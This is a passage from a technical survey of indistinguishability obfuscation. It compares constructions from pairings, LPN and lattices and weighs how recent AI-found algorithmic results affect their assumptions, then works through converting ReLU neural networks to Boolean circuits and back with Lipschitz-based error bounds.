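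One consequence was the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme that does not depend on any lattice problem. Only the final step to iO needs subexponential hardness. If the three assumptions hold with polynomial hardness, they still give functional encryption for all circuits that remains secure when holders of different keys pool them.

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) replaced the local generator with another noisy-equations problem, sparse LPN. The arithmetic is modulo 2, and each equation involves only a constant number of the n unknown bits. The assumption is that, for some positive constants ε and δ, the right-hand sides of n^(1+ε) such equations look random if each is wrong with probability 1/n^δ.

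In a generator built from sparse LPN, the unknown bits are part of the seed, and each equation uses only t of them. The generator also has to produce the errors, however, and this stops it from being local. A bit that equals 1 with probability 1/1024 needs at least ten fair coin tosses, and the number of tosses grows as errors become rarer with increasing n. Ragavan and colleagues instead choose the positions of the errors first and compress the list of errors into small matrices, much as Jain and colleagues compress their corrections. The resulting seed is not uniformly random, but they prove that iO doesn't require it to be.

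Another problem is that a random set of sparse equations is occasionally insecure. For example, two equations might involve exactly the same unknowns, and their right-hand sides would then nearly always agree. The probability of drawing an insecure set is small, but still too large for a subexponential assumption. Ragavan and colleagues solve this by combining several encryption schemes so that the combination is secure as long as one of them is.

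Their more general theorem needs only two weaker kinds of generator, which exist if either local generators with polynomial stretch or sparse LPN is secure. A proof of iO would therefore remain if only one of these two were broken. They also suggest that sparse LPN over large fields might replace ordinary LPN, which would leave only DLIN and two forms of sparse LPN as assumptions, but they do not work this out.

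### How much the theorem settles

The theorem arguably settles whether iO is possible, at least for cryptographers who already accept unproved assumptions. None of the three assumptions in the 2022 version was invented for obfuscation, and earlier researchers had tried to break all of them for other reasons. The constants can also be chosen freely, so an attack on LPN with an error rate of 1/√ℓ would not affect the theorem, since the construction can use the noisier version with rate 1/ℓ^0.1. Buterin, who is blunt about how slow these constructions are, agrees that cryptographers now know how to achieve iO under "reasonable security assumptions".

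Still, the proof needs all its assumptions at once, so breaking either DLIN or LPN over large fields would invalidate it and reopen the question. Someone who is 95% confident in each of three independent assumptions should be only about 86% confident in all three. The subexponential versions are also stronger than what many other applications need. Recent progress in AI is another reason for caution. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that OpenAI's release of more than 300 mathematical results in October 2026 worried some leading cryptographers.

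Pairings are the most vulnerable part of the construction, because a large quantum computer could use Shor's 1994 algorithm to recover x from g^x in polynomial time. It could then read the private values in the ciphertexts and break the obfuscation. The other two assumptions have no known weakness of this kind, but removing the pairings would be difficult because any assumptions that give both iO and one-way functions also give public-key encryption. Of the three assumptions, only DLIN is known to give public-key encryption by itself, and nobody knows how to get it from the other two together at the parameters the theorem uses. Jain and colleagues say that building iO from well-studied assumptions that resist quantum computers is an open problem. Lattice-based candidates may resist quantum computers, but they need newer assumptions.

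The quantum threat matters even before such a computer exists, because customers could keep their copies of an obfuscated program until one is available to break it. A website can switch to new encryption for future messages, but a company cannot recall the copies it has already distributed.

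## Rival constructions and the state of the assumptions

A large quantum computer would break the pairings in Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction, so cryptographers have looked for ways to build iO without pairings. Most of the alternatives start from LWE, which has no known efficient quantum attack. But they all add assumptions that are only a few years old, and attackers have found flaws in most of those assumptions. Another approach, local mixing, scrambles the circuit itself and has no security proof based on a standard problem.

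### Opening an encrypted truth table

The lattice constructions begin with an easier task, obfuscating circuits whose truth tables are small enough to write out. The obfuscator can take time polynomial in the size of the table, but its output must be substantially shorter than the table, so it can't just print the table. For example, a circuit with 20 input bits and one output bit has a table of 1,048,576 bits, and the output might be 250,000 bits long. Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, note that a solution to this easier problem is enough to build iO for all circuits, assuming LWE.

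The usual plan has three steps:

1. The obfuscator encrypts the circuit with fully homomorphic encryption and publishes the result.
2. The user computes on the encrypted circuit to get an encryption of its whole truth table.
3. The obfuscator publishes a short hint that lets the user decrypt the table and nothing else.

The third step is the difficult one. An LWE encryption of a string m of M bits can take the form

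c = sA + e + (q/2)m modulo q,

where A is a public matrix with n rows and M columns, s is a secret vector of n numbers, and e contains small errors. Anyone who knows s can subtract sA and round away the errors. With n = 1,000 and M = 1,000,000, a thousand numbers are enough to decrypt a million bits, so a short hint is possible in principle.

The hint can't be s itself, because s protects other ciphertexts too. The obfuscator could add an encryption of zeros, c′ = s′A + e′, under a new random secret s′. This gives

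c + c′ = (s + s′)A + (e + e′) + (q/2)m,

and the obfuscator could then publish s + s′, which reveals nothing about s by itself. But c′ contains a million numbers, so publishing it would make the output longer than the table. The obfuscator has to generate c′ from something much shorter.

Anyone who decrypts the table also learns e + e′, which is a problem because e depends on the hidden circuit. As with LPN, an attacker who learned the errors could find s by Gaussian elimination. The new errors e′ therefore have to hide e, even though e′ also comes from a short description.

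Hsieh and colleagues call the assumptions behind these constructions "LWE-with-hints". Under each assumption, certain LWE ciphertexts stay secure even when the attacker has a hint.

### Circular security

An encryption scheme is circularly secure if it stays secure after someone publishes an encryption of its own secret key. Cryptographers already assume this when they build fully homomorphic encryption that can run circuits of any depth. Gay and Pass (2021) built iO from stronger versions of the assumption, as did Brakerski, Döttling and colleagues (2020) in *Factoring and Pairings are not Necessary for iO*. Their obfuscators combine a homomorphic scheme with a scheme that has short hints, and each scheme encrypts secrets of the other.

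These constructions need more than ordinary circular security, because the user also sees a hint derived from the random numbers used for encryption. Computing on ciphertexts combines their random numbers into a new value, R_f, which would open the resulting ciphertext. Publishing R_f alone could reveal the key, so the obfuscator adds R₀, the randomness from a fresh encryption of zero, and publishes R_f + R₀. For example, if R_f is below 1,000 and R₀ is a random number up to 10^30, the sum reveals practically nothing about R_f.

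This works only if R_f and R₀ are independent. Gay and Pass's assumption also covers computations that use the fresh encryption of zero as an input, and then R_f can depend on R₀. As a toy example, suppose a computation makes R_f odd exactly when R₀ is odd. Their sum is then always even, while a random number is even only half the time. Cryptanalysts found a computation that produces a detectable bias, so the assumption is false as stated.

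### Evasive LWE

Evasive LWE concerns a different kind of hint. Let B and P be public matrices, and let K be a matrix of small numbers for which BK = P. Someone who has the LWE sample sB + e and the hint K can compute

(sB + e)K = sP + eK,

which is an LWE sample for P. The assumption is that K is useful for nothing else. More precisely, if sB + e and sP + e′ look random together when e′ is fresh noise, then sB + e must still look random to someone who holds K.

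The weak point is eK, because it is computed from e and the public K rather than drawn as fresh noise. If an attacker finds a combination in which the terms containing s cancel, the remainder reveals information about e. Attackers used the same idea to break multilinear maps. Researchers had believed evasive LWE avoided such attacks, but in 2025 Hsieh and colleagues found one against versions that other cryptographers had used to obfuscate programs with random-looking outputs. Earlier counterexamples were more contrived and gave the attacker an obfuscated helper program.

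Those versions are "private-coin", meaning that whoever sets up the matrices can keep some of the random choices secret. Many cryptographers considered public-coin versions safer. Agrawal, Modi and colleagues then found the first attacks on those too, in *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*. One of their targets was an assumption that combines evasive LWE with circular security.

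Hsieh and colleagues compared the main assumptions by the information that each reveals beyond the LWE samples:

| Assumption | What the attackers exploited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circular security with masked randomness (Gay and Pass) | The masked randomness | Counterexample |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples (Wee and Wichs) | The revealed errors | Counterexample |
| Subspace flooding | The hint about the LWE secrets | Attack |
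| Private-coin evasive LWE | The revealed errors | Counterexample |
| Circular security with random opening, or CRO (Hsieh and colleagues) | – | None known in 2025 |

A counterexample shows that an assumption fails for some permitted choice of circuit or set-up. This invalidates a proof that relied on the assumption holding for every permitted choice, but it does not necessarily break the obfuscator, because its designers may be able to choose differently. The attack on subspace flooding was more direct, since the attackers turned the hint into linear equations and solved them for the secrets.

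### Random openings

Hsieh and colleagues designed CRO to avoid these weaknesses. Their hint also has the form R_f + R₀, but the computation behind R_f never uses the fresh encryption of zero, so the two parts are independent. The hint on its own therefore looks like a random matrix of small numbers.

The hint also satisfies an exact equation. With evasive LWE, multiplying a sample by the hint gives an approximate result, and the difference reveals information about the errors. With CRO, the same multiplication gives a ciphertext that the user could already compute from the published data, so it reveals nothing new. An attacker would have to combine the hint with the samples in some less obvious way. Hsieh and colleagues know of such attacks only in contrived cases where the attacker receives extra information that CRO does not provide.

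CRO is also a single, fully specified assumption, which gives cryptanalysts a definite target. It depends on the size of the circuit and the lengths of its input and output, but not on what the circuit does, so nobody can refute it by choosing a contrived circuit. No attack on it appears to have been public by December 2026, but it was then little more than a year old, and its predecessors had also looked plausible when they were new.

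*Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025), presented at the same conference, proposes a similar solution. Its hints are as random as possible, given that they must decrypt the right answer. Generating such hints efficiently requires special matrices that let the obfuscator change the LWE secret afterwards. The security of these matrices depends on NTRU, an older lattice problem, and the obfuscator also needs a new assumption called Equivocal LWE.

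As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof of iO from LWE alone, and Hsieh and colleagues consider that goal far off. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) proves that, if LWE is subexponentially hard, iO for all circuits follows from a suitable form of iO for pseudorandom functions alone. A pseudorandom function produces a long random-looking string from a short key, much as the lattice constructions must produce c′ from something short. Obfuscating these functions without a new assumption remains an open problem.

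### Diamond iO

Diamond iO, the 2025 construction that replaces a slow recursion with matrix products, relies on evasive LWE. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, explains how it works. For each wire of a circuit there is a public matrix B, and the user holds an encoding of the bit m on that wire:

c = s(B − mG) + e.

Here s is secret, e is a small error, and G is a fixed matrix built from powers of two. Any matrix X can be written as G times a matrix of bits, G⁻¹(X). Given encodings of the bits on wires a and b, a user who knows m_b can multiply the two bits by computing

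c_out = m_b c_a + c_b G⁻¹(B_a).

The terms m_b sB_a cancel, which leaves s(B_out − m_a m_b G) plus a somewhat larger error, where B_out = B_b G⁻¹(B_a). B_out depends on the circuit's wiring and not on the bits. After a whole computation, the result is therefore encoded under a matrix B_final that identifies the circuit the user ran. The obfuscator publishes data for extracting the answer, and this data works only with the correct B_final.

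The user has to know most of the bits to do this, so the obfuscator first hides the secret part of the program with fully homomorphic encryption. The user runs the homomorphic computation on these encodings and sees only encrypted bits. Decryption then multiplies the resulting ciphertext by the decryption key. The user knows the ciphertext but has only an encoding of the key, which is enough because the multiplication rule requires knowing only one of the two values.

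The user also needs encodings for whatever input they choose. Publishing an encoding of both 0 and 1 for each input wire would be fatal, because subtracting one from the other gives

(sB + e) − (s(B − G) + e′) = sG + (e − e′),

and anyone can recover s from this, since G consists of powers of two. Diamond iO instead has the user start with one vector and multiply it by one of two published matrices for each input bit. The secret changes with each choice, so subtracting encodings for two different inputs no longer cancels the terms with B. Cryptographers had used a similar chain of matrices since 2015 to run entire programs, but that turned out to be insecure. Diamond iO uses it only to prepare the input.

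Suegami and colleagues base the scheme on LWE, private-coin evasive LWE and a new assumption about such matrix products, "all-product LWE". Exact products have an obvious pattern. For example, if a program with 20 input bits multiplies ten-by-ten matrices and outputs one number, its outputs fill a 1,024-by-1,024 table with a row for each setting of the first ten bits and a column for each setting of the last ten. The table has rank at most 10, because every entry is the product of a row vector and a column vector of length ten. A random table would almost certainly have a rank close to 1,024. Suegami and colleagues explain why the known rank-based attack does not apply to their assumption.

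These assumptions give security only for programs whose outputs look random. Extending the scheme to all circuits requires the pseudorandom oracle model, the idealised setting that Jain, Lin, Luo and Wichs used for ideal obfuscation.

Diamond iO's main attraction is speed, although it is still too slow to use. Buterin describes its assumptions as "braver" than those of more conservative constructions. The counterexamples to private-coin evasive LWE show that the general assumption can't be trusted without checking how a scheme uses it, but they do not show that Diamond iO is insecure. PSE, an Ethereum research group, lists cryptanalysis of both evasive and all-product LWE as later work in its project roadmap.

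### Local mixing

Ran Canetti and co-authors use local mixing, which involves neither lattices nor elliptic curves. Buterin explains in *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) that the method repeatedly replaces small parts of a circuit with different gates that do the same thing, until nothing recognisable should remain.

The first step is to make the circuit reversible, so that no gate merges two different states into one. An AND gate is not reversible because it turns 00, 01 and 10 all into 0. A long random sequence of such gates would lose so much information that few outputs remained possible. Local mixing uses a gate on three wires, A, B and C, that flips C unless A is 0 and B is 1, and leaves A and B unchanged. Two of these gates can replace an ordinary gate if the circuit has spare wires with known starting values. For example, a circuit that uses eight ordinary gates to add a pair of two-bit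 numbers becomes a reversible circuit with 16 gates and 14 wires.

The mixing step then changes a few neighbouring gates at a time. The simplest change inserts two copies of the same gate, which cancel each other out. Many other changes are possible, even on three wires. The gate can be placed on them in six ways, so there are 6^10, or about 60 million, sequences of ten gates. Each sequence rearranges the eight possible states of the wires, and only 40,320 rearrangements exist, so on average at least about 1,500 sequences have the same effect.

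Mixing alone leaves some weaknesses. A user could set the spare wires to values the designer did not intend, or run the circuit backwards. So before mixing, the obfuscator adds wires and gates meant to keep such misuse from revealing information. It also rewrites the circuit to remove other patterns that mixing has trouble erasing.

If NP and coNP are different, polynomially many local replacements can't connect every pair of equivalent circuits, so for some pairs local mixing never turns both into the same circuit. Local mixing could still satisfy the definition of iO, but only if no efficient attacker can tell the mixed versions of these pairs apart.

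Nobody has shown that spotting the difference would require solving a problem that cryptographers already believe is hard. Buterin compares local mixing to the design of hash functions, which also lack such proofs and earned trust by surviving decades of attempted attacks. Local mixing's designers hope that AI will shorten this process to a few years. Buterin calls this "a wild and risky bet", because earlier attempts to hide keys inside running code have a poor record. No quantum attack on local mixing is known, but Hsieh and colleagues warn that approaches without a reduction risk relying on "security by obscurity". For now, there is much less reason to trust local mixing than the construction from pairings, LPN and local generators.

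### The exponential-time hypothesis

OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 sounds like bad news for every construction that assumes subexponential hardness. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the new algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

apart from a polynomial factor. The version checked with the proof assistant Lean has (log log n)² in place of log log n. Both exponents eventually fall below cn for every positive c, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

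iO needs much less than the hypothesis claimed. Its proofs require hardness against attacks that take time 2^(n^c) for some positive constant c, which can be as small as 0.01. For any c below 1, the new algorithm is slower than that, because

(n log log n / √(log n)) / n^c = n^(1−c) × log log n / √(log n),

and n^(1−c) grows much faster than √(log n). Take n = 2^10000, for example, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored. The algorithm's exponent is about 0.13n, while n^0.99 is n divided by 2^100. The algorithm therefore refutes assumptions of hardness against time 2^(cn), but not those against 2^(n^c) with c below 1.

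Goldreich's local generator illustrates the effect on iO. If each output bit depends on five seed bits, finding an n-bit seed is a satisfiability problem with n variables and constraints of fixed size. Trying every seed takes about 2^n attempts. The new algorithm is faster for large enough n, but only by the small factor in the exponent, and it has more work to do on problems that need extra variables when translated into 3-SAT. The theorem of Jain, Lin and Sahai already tolerates much larger losses, since the best attacks on discrete logarithms in the second group of a pairing take roughly 2^(λ^(1/3)) steps. Szeider calculated that the new algorithm also brings no practical speed-up.

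Researchers have nevertheless begun to apply it to cryptography. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation written by ChatGPT under the direction of the cryptographer Nigel Smart, gives an attack on LWE with extra algebraic structure, where the secret consists of bits and the errors lie in a known range. With m samples from a ring of degree n, and numbers reduced to r bits, the attack takes time 2^(O(mnr/√(log(mnr)))). This again improves the exponent by less than any power of n, and the document does not claim a practical attack.

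### Structured and unstructured lattices

A quantum attack that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 matters more for iO. It applies to structured lattices, which save space by generating a large matrix from a few numbers. An ordinary LWE matrix with n rows and n columns contains n² independent numbers. The structured version uses n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and obtains each new row by multiplying by X, with X^n replaced by −1. For n = 4, the numbers a, b, c and d give

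| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | d |
| −d | a | b | c |
| −c | −d | a | b |
| −b | −c | −d | a |

For n = 1,024, this reduces about a million numbers to 1,024. A module lattice combines several such blocks, and its rank k measures how many.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group reviewed the attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed rank and degrees n that are powers of two, a quantum computer could solve certain module-lattice problems in time n^(O(log n)). This quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than 2^(n^c) for every positive c. Ignoring constants, n^(log₂ n) is 2^900 at n = 2^30, whereas 2^√n is 2^32768.

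Unlike the algorithm for 3-SAT, this attack rules out subexponential hardness, at least for the affected problems and against quantum computers. If an obfuscator's security proof relied on that hardness, it would no longer show that the obfuscator resists quantum attacks. Raising the rank along with the security parameter might restore the hardness, since the exponent in the running time also contains a polynomial in k, but it would reduce the savings.

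The consequences for encryption in use are much smaller. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and increase k for more security. CIRG estimated that attacking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks need. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but it is unclear whether it will become practical.

The construction of Cini and colleagues is the iO candidate most exposed to the attack, because it uses NTRU. An NTRU public key is the quotient of two secret polynomials with small coefficients, which an attacker tries to recover. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, includes a signature standard based on NTRU among the systems whose security analysis the attack could affect. This does not establish that the attack extends to the exact version of NTRU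 that Cini and colleagues need.

CRO uses ordinary matrices of numbers modulo q, so it lacks the structure that the attack exploits. Plain LWE, on which Branco and colleagues rely, also lacks it. Diamond iO's assumptions are variants of LWE that can be stated for unstructured matrices. However, an implementation might use polynomial rings to save space, and its designers would then have to take the attack into account. Local mixing and the 2022 construction of Jain, Lin and Sahai use no lattices.

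The same research gives some reassurance about unstructured lattices. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on them and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems of either kind. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security and adds that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen their theoretical foundation. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees that the research does not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices, though she co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption. But this evidence concerns LWE without hints, and most of the broken iO assumptions failed because of the hints, while LWE remained secure.

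Against attackers without quantum computers, the construction from pairings, LPN and local generators therefore still has the strongest support. Against attackers with quantum computers, the options are constructions based on newer assumptions such as CRO and an approach with no reduction. The AI companies' undisclosed discoveries could change this assessment, but the NSA did not name the algorithms at risk (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*), so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries affect any assumption behind iO.

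## Turning a neural network into a circuit and back

iO works on circuits, which handle bits, while a neural network computes with real numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore need one conversion before the obfuscation and another after it. Since iO leaves the circuit's outputs unchanged, any difference between the original network and the final one comes from the conversions.

Converting a neural network into a circuit is routine, because a computer does much the same thing whenever it runs a network. Converting the circuit back into a network is harder, because a circuit takes bits as input and a ReLU network can't reliably extract the bits of a real number.

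### From network to circuit

Suppose a network f takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and returns one number between 0 and 1. Inputs with a different range can be rescaled to fit. The conversion has a precision parameter k and works in three steps:

1. Write each input in binary and keep the first k digits after the point. This turns n numbers into nk bits.
2. Run a circuit C that does the network's arithmetic on those bits.
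3. Read the output bits b1, b2, …, bm as the binary fraction b1/2 + b2/4 + … + bm/2^m.

Kalavasis and colleagues write T_k for the truncation and T⁻¹ for the reading of the output, so the whole procedure computes T⁻¹(C(T_k(x))).

For example, if f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and k = 3, truncating the input 0.7 (0.1011… in binary) leaves 0.101, which is 0.625. Doubling a binary number moves the point one place to the right, which gives 1.01. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.01, which is 0.25. If the first bit were 0, 2x − 1 would be negative and the answer would be 0. The circuit therefore needs only two gates, with outputs b1 AND b2 and b1 AND b3. For the input 0.7, it outputs 0.25, while the network outputs 0.4.

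The same method works for larger networks, but they need more gates. Multiplying by a fixed weight takes shifts and additions, which processors already perform with AND, OR and NOT gates. ReLU takes few gates. If an extra bit records whether a number is negative, the circuit flips that bit and combines it with each of the number's other bits through an AND gate, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

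The circuit can do all this arithmetic without rounding. If the inputs have 16 binary places and the weights have 10, the results of the first layer have 26 places, those of the second have 36, and so on. The number of places grows in proportion to the number of layers, so it stays manageable. (An output of exactly 1 is an exception, because m bits only reach 1 − 2^(−m).)

The error therefore comes from truncating the inputs, and its size depends on how steep the network is. A network has Lipschitz constant L if

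|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the largest change in any single input number. Truncation lowers each number by at most 1/2^k, so the output moves by at most L/2^k. In the example L is 2, so the bound is 2/8 = 0.25, and the actual error was 0.15.

Theorem 3.6 of Kalavasis and colleagues puts this together. Let s be the network's size, meaning the total number of bits in its parameters. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in s, n and k produces a circuit C, also of polynomial size, such that for every x

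|f(x) − T⁻¹(C(T_k(x)))| ≤ L/2^k.

The theorem includes a second inequality, which the return journey needs. For all x and x′,

|T⁻¹(C(T_k(x))) − T⁻¹(C(T_k(x′)))| ≤ L/2^(k−1) + L × ‖x − x′‖.

The inequality holds because the distance between the circuit's answers at x and x′ is at most the sum of three distances, from the circuit's answer at x to f(x), from f(x) to f(x′), and from f(x′) to the circuit's answer at x′. Plotted against x, the circuit's answers form a staircase, and the inequality limits the height of the steps.

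### Gates as ReLU units

To turn a circuit into a network, one replaces each gate with a formula that a ReLU network can compute. With ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the formulas are

a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)

a OR b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

NOT a = 1 − a.

The table checks them on all possible bits.

| a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | 1 − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
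| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An AND or OR gate takes one unit. A NOT gate takes none, because it can be folded into the next unit's weights. For example, (NOT a) AND b is ReLU((1 − a) + b − 1) = ReLU(b − a). If a later layer uses a bit, the layers in between can pass it along unchanged, since ReLU(a) = a when a is 0 or 1. The output unit computes the weighted sum b1/2 + b2/4 + ….

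The two-gate circuit from the example becomes

y = ReLU(b1 + b2 − 1)/2 + ReLU(b1 + b3 − 1)/4.

As long as b1, b2 and b3 really are bits, this network agrees with the circuit exactly.

### Reading bits from a real number

The finished network, however, receives 0.7 rather than the bits 1, 0 and 1, so it has to compute the bits itself. The first bit of x is 0 below one half and 1 from one half upwards, so it jumps at one half. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can't reproduce this jump exactly. If it outputs 0 for an input below one half and 1 for an input above, it must output every value in between for inputs between those two.

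The best a network can do is a steep ramp. Let clamp(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), the earlier example of a two-unit network, which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. The network estimates the first bit as

b1 = clamp(S × (x − 1/2)),

where S is a large slope. It then subtracts b1/2 from x and compares the remainder with 1/4 in the same way to get b2, subtracts b2/4, compares with 1/8, and so on.

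With S = 64, this works for x = 0.7. The first bit is clamp(12.8) = 1, which leaves a remainder of 0.2. The second bit is clamp(−3.2) = 0, and the third is clamp(4.8) = 1.

For x = 0.505, just above the boundary, the network gives a wrong answer. The first "bit" is clamp(0.32) = 0.32. Subtracting half of that from x leaves 0.345, so the second bit is 1 and the third is 0. With 0.32, 1 and 0 as inputs, the converted gates give y = 0.16. The correct bits are 1, 0 and 0, for which the circuit returns 0. It also returns 0 for 0, 1 and 1, the bits on the other side of the boundary, so the network's answer does not lie between the two neighbouring answers. A steeper ramp would narrow the problem region but could not remove it.

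Kalavasis and colleagues adapt a solution from Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, who needed to imitate Boolean circuits with continuous functions in order to prove that certain optimisation problems are hard. The network runs the circuit on several points near x and takes the median of the answers. With N = 2^k, it does the following:

1. Make 2n + 1 samples by adding 0, 1/(4nN), 2/(4nN), …, 2n/(4nN) to all n inputs at once.
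2. Read k bits from each input of each sample, using ramps with a slope of at least 8nN.
3. Run a separate copy of the converted circuit on each sample's bits.
4. Output the median of the 2n + 1 answers.

The boundaries are the multiples of 1/N. A sample can be misread only if one of its inputs lies less than 1/(8nN) from a boundary. Consecutive samples are 1/(4nN) apart, so at most one sample puts a given input that close to a given boundary. The samples span only half the distance between boundaries, so each input comes that close to at most one boundary. Each of the n inputs can therefore cause at most one sample to be misread, which leaves at least n + 1 of the 2n + 1 samples read correctly.

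Because the good samples are a majority, the median is either a good answer or lies between two good answers, no matter how wrong the others are. For x = 0.505, with n = 1 and N = 8, the three samples give:

| Sample | Bits read | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.32, 1, 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.53625 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5675 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The median is 0, which is correct. The average would be about 0.05. Earlier proofs that Nash equilibria are hard to find used the average, but Fearnley and colleagues needed more accuracy and noticed that a single bad sample could make the average too inaccurate.

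Taking a median doesn't require any new kind of unit. A network can sort numbers by repeatedly comparing two of them, using

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a).

Kalavasis and colleagues state in their appendix that at least n + 2 samples are good. This is a small error, because in the example n is 1 and only two samples are good. Fearnley and colleagues proved the correct count of n + 1, which is enough for the argument.

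Theorem 3.7 states the result. Suppose a circuit C has M gates, and its answer T⁻¹(C(T_k(x))) changes by at most ε whenever no input changes by more than 1/2^k. Then an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n, k and M produces a ReLU network g, also of polynomial size, such that for every x

|T⁻¹(C(T_k(x))) − g(x)| ≤ 2ε.

The condition on ε rules out circuits that no continuous function could follow. For example, a circuit that outputs the last of its k input bits switches between 0 and 1/2 at every step of the staircase. Its ε is 1/2, so the theorem's error bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. A circuit made from a network with a moderate L has much lower steps, by the second inequality of Theorem 3.6.

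### The error of a round trip

Take a network with L = 10 and keep k = 16 bits of each input. On the way out, the error is at most

L/2^k = 10/65,536 ≈ 0.00015.

For the way back, Theorem 3.6 limits how much the circuit's answer can change when no input moves by more than 1/2^k:

ε = L/2^(k−1) + L/2^k = 3L/2^k ≈ 0.00046.

Theorem 3.7 then allows an error of 2ε = 6L/2^k, or about 0.0009. The total error of the round trip is at most 7L/2^k, or about 0.0011, and each extra bit halves this bound. If a classifier outputs "yes" when f(x) is above 0.5, its output could change only if f(x) is within 0.0011 of 0.5.

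These bounds are loose. Fearnley and colleagues show that after truncation, every good sample is within 1/2^k of x in every input. The circuit's answer for a good sample is the value of f at that truncated point, so it differs from f(x) by at most L/2^k. The median lies between two such answers, or equals one, so the round trip introduces an error of at most L/2^k, about 0.00015. Theorem 3.7 doesn't use this argument because it applies to any circuit, including one that didn't come from a network.

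For some inputs, converting the network to a circuit and back adds no error. If every input is a multiple of 1/2^k, truncation does not change it. All the samples except the unshifted one then lie between boundaries and have the correct bits, so the median is exactly f(x), however large L is. This is true of an image whose pixels have 256 possible brightness levels, if level j is represented as j/256 and k is at least 8. The samples are not necessary for such inputs, because raising each input by half a step before reading its bits would also avoid the boundaries.

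Between those points, the converted network has nearly the same values as the original but a very different shape. In the three-bit example, the original rises steadily with slope 2. The converted network is flat for seven-eighths of each step and rises the full height of the step in the remaining eighth. Its slope is 16 near x = 0.6 and steeper in some other places. Converting this network again would therefore take more bits than converting the original did.

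### When L is large or unknown

With k = 16 and L above 65,536, the bound L/2^k exceeds 1, which says nothing about an output between 0 and 1. The remedy is to keep more bits. By the cautious bound of 7L/2^k, an error of at most 0.001 requires the following precision:

| L | Bits per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 10^4 | 27 |
| 10^40 | 146 |
| 10^264 | 890 |

The number of bits per input grows only with the logarithm of the Lipschitz constant L, so the conversions remain polynomial even for very steep networks. They also remain polynomial when L is unknown, because every ReLU network can be written as a circuit of additions, subtractions, maxima, minima and multiplications by constants, and Fearnley and colleagues prove that such a circuit has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2^(size²). This bound is enough for a proof but impractical to use, since a circuit of size 1,000 would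 need about a million bits per input.

Calculating L exactly is NP-hard (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*), and even approximating it is infeasible under the exponential-time hypothesis (*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, 2026). OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so the approximation result needs a new basis, but NP-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis.

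An upper bound is easy to calculate. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, gives the standard one, which is the product of the most that each layer's weights can stretch any vector. ReLU units never stretch distances, so they don't raise the bound. But the input that one layer stretches most is rarely stretched most by the next layer, and the overestimates multiply. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the resulting exponential growth with depth as an unsolved problem for such estimates.

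For real networks the overestimate can be huge. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares the product bound with a lower bound, the steepest slope found at actual data points. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the two differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. Relying on the product bound instead of the lower bound would mean keeping about 133 more bits of each input.

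The steepest slope is probably much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound. In a two-dimensional example small enough to search densely, Khromov and Singh estimated the steepest slope at 144, with a lower bound of 136 and an upper bound of 389. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they also blended the training images where the slopes were steepest, and the slopes at these blends were less than twice as large. Neither test rules out a steeper slope elsewhere, so the lower bound gives a sensible choice of k but not a guaranteed one.

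A guarantee for particular inputs is more realistic. The error at x depends only on how steep the network is within 1/2^k of x. Xu and Sivaranjani calculate certified upper bounds on the slope in small regions like this, and these come close to the exact slope as the region shrinks. Such bounds could certify the round trip for a given input even when the global L is unknown.

Developers can also control L during training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two small image classifiers that were both 45% accurate, one with an upper bound on L of 7,618.8 and the other with 15.2. The smaller bound requires nine fewer bits per input. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed an image classifier whose L cannot exceed 1 and scaled it to between one and two billion parameters. They measure changes by Euclidean length,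 which for an image of 150,528 numbers can be up to 388 times the largest single change. Allowing for that adds nine bits, and 22 bits per input would still be enough.

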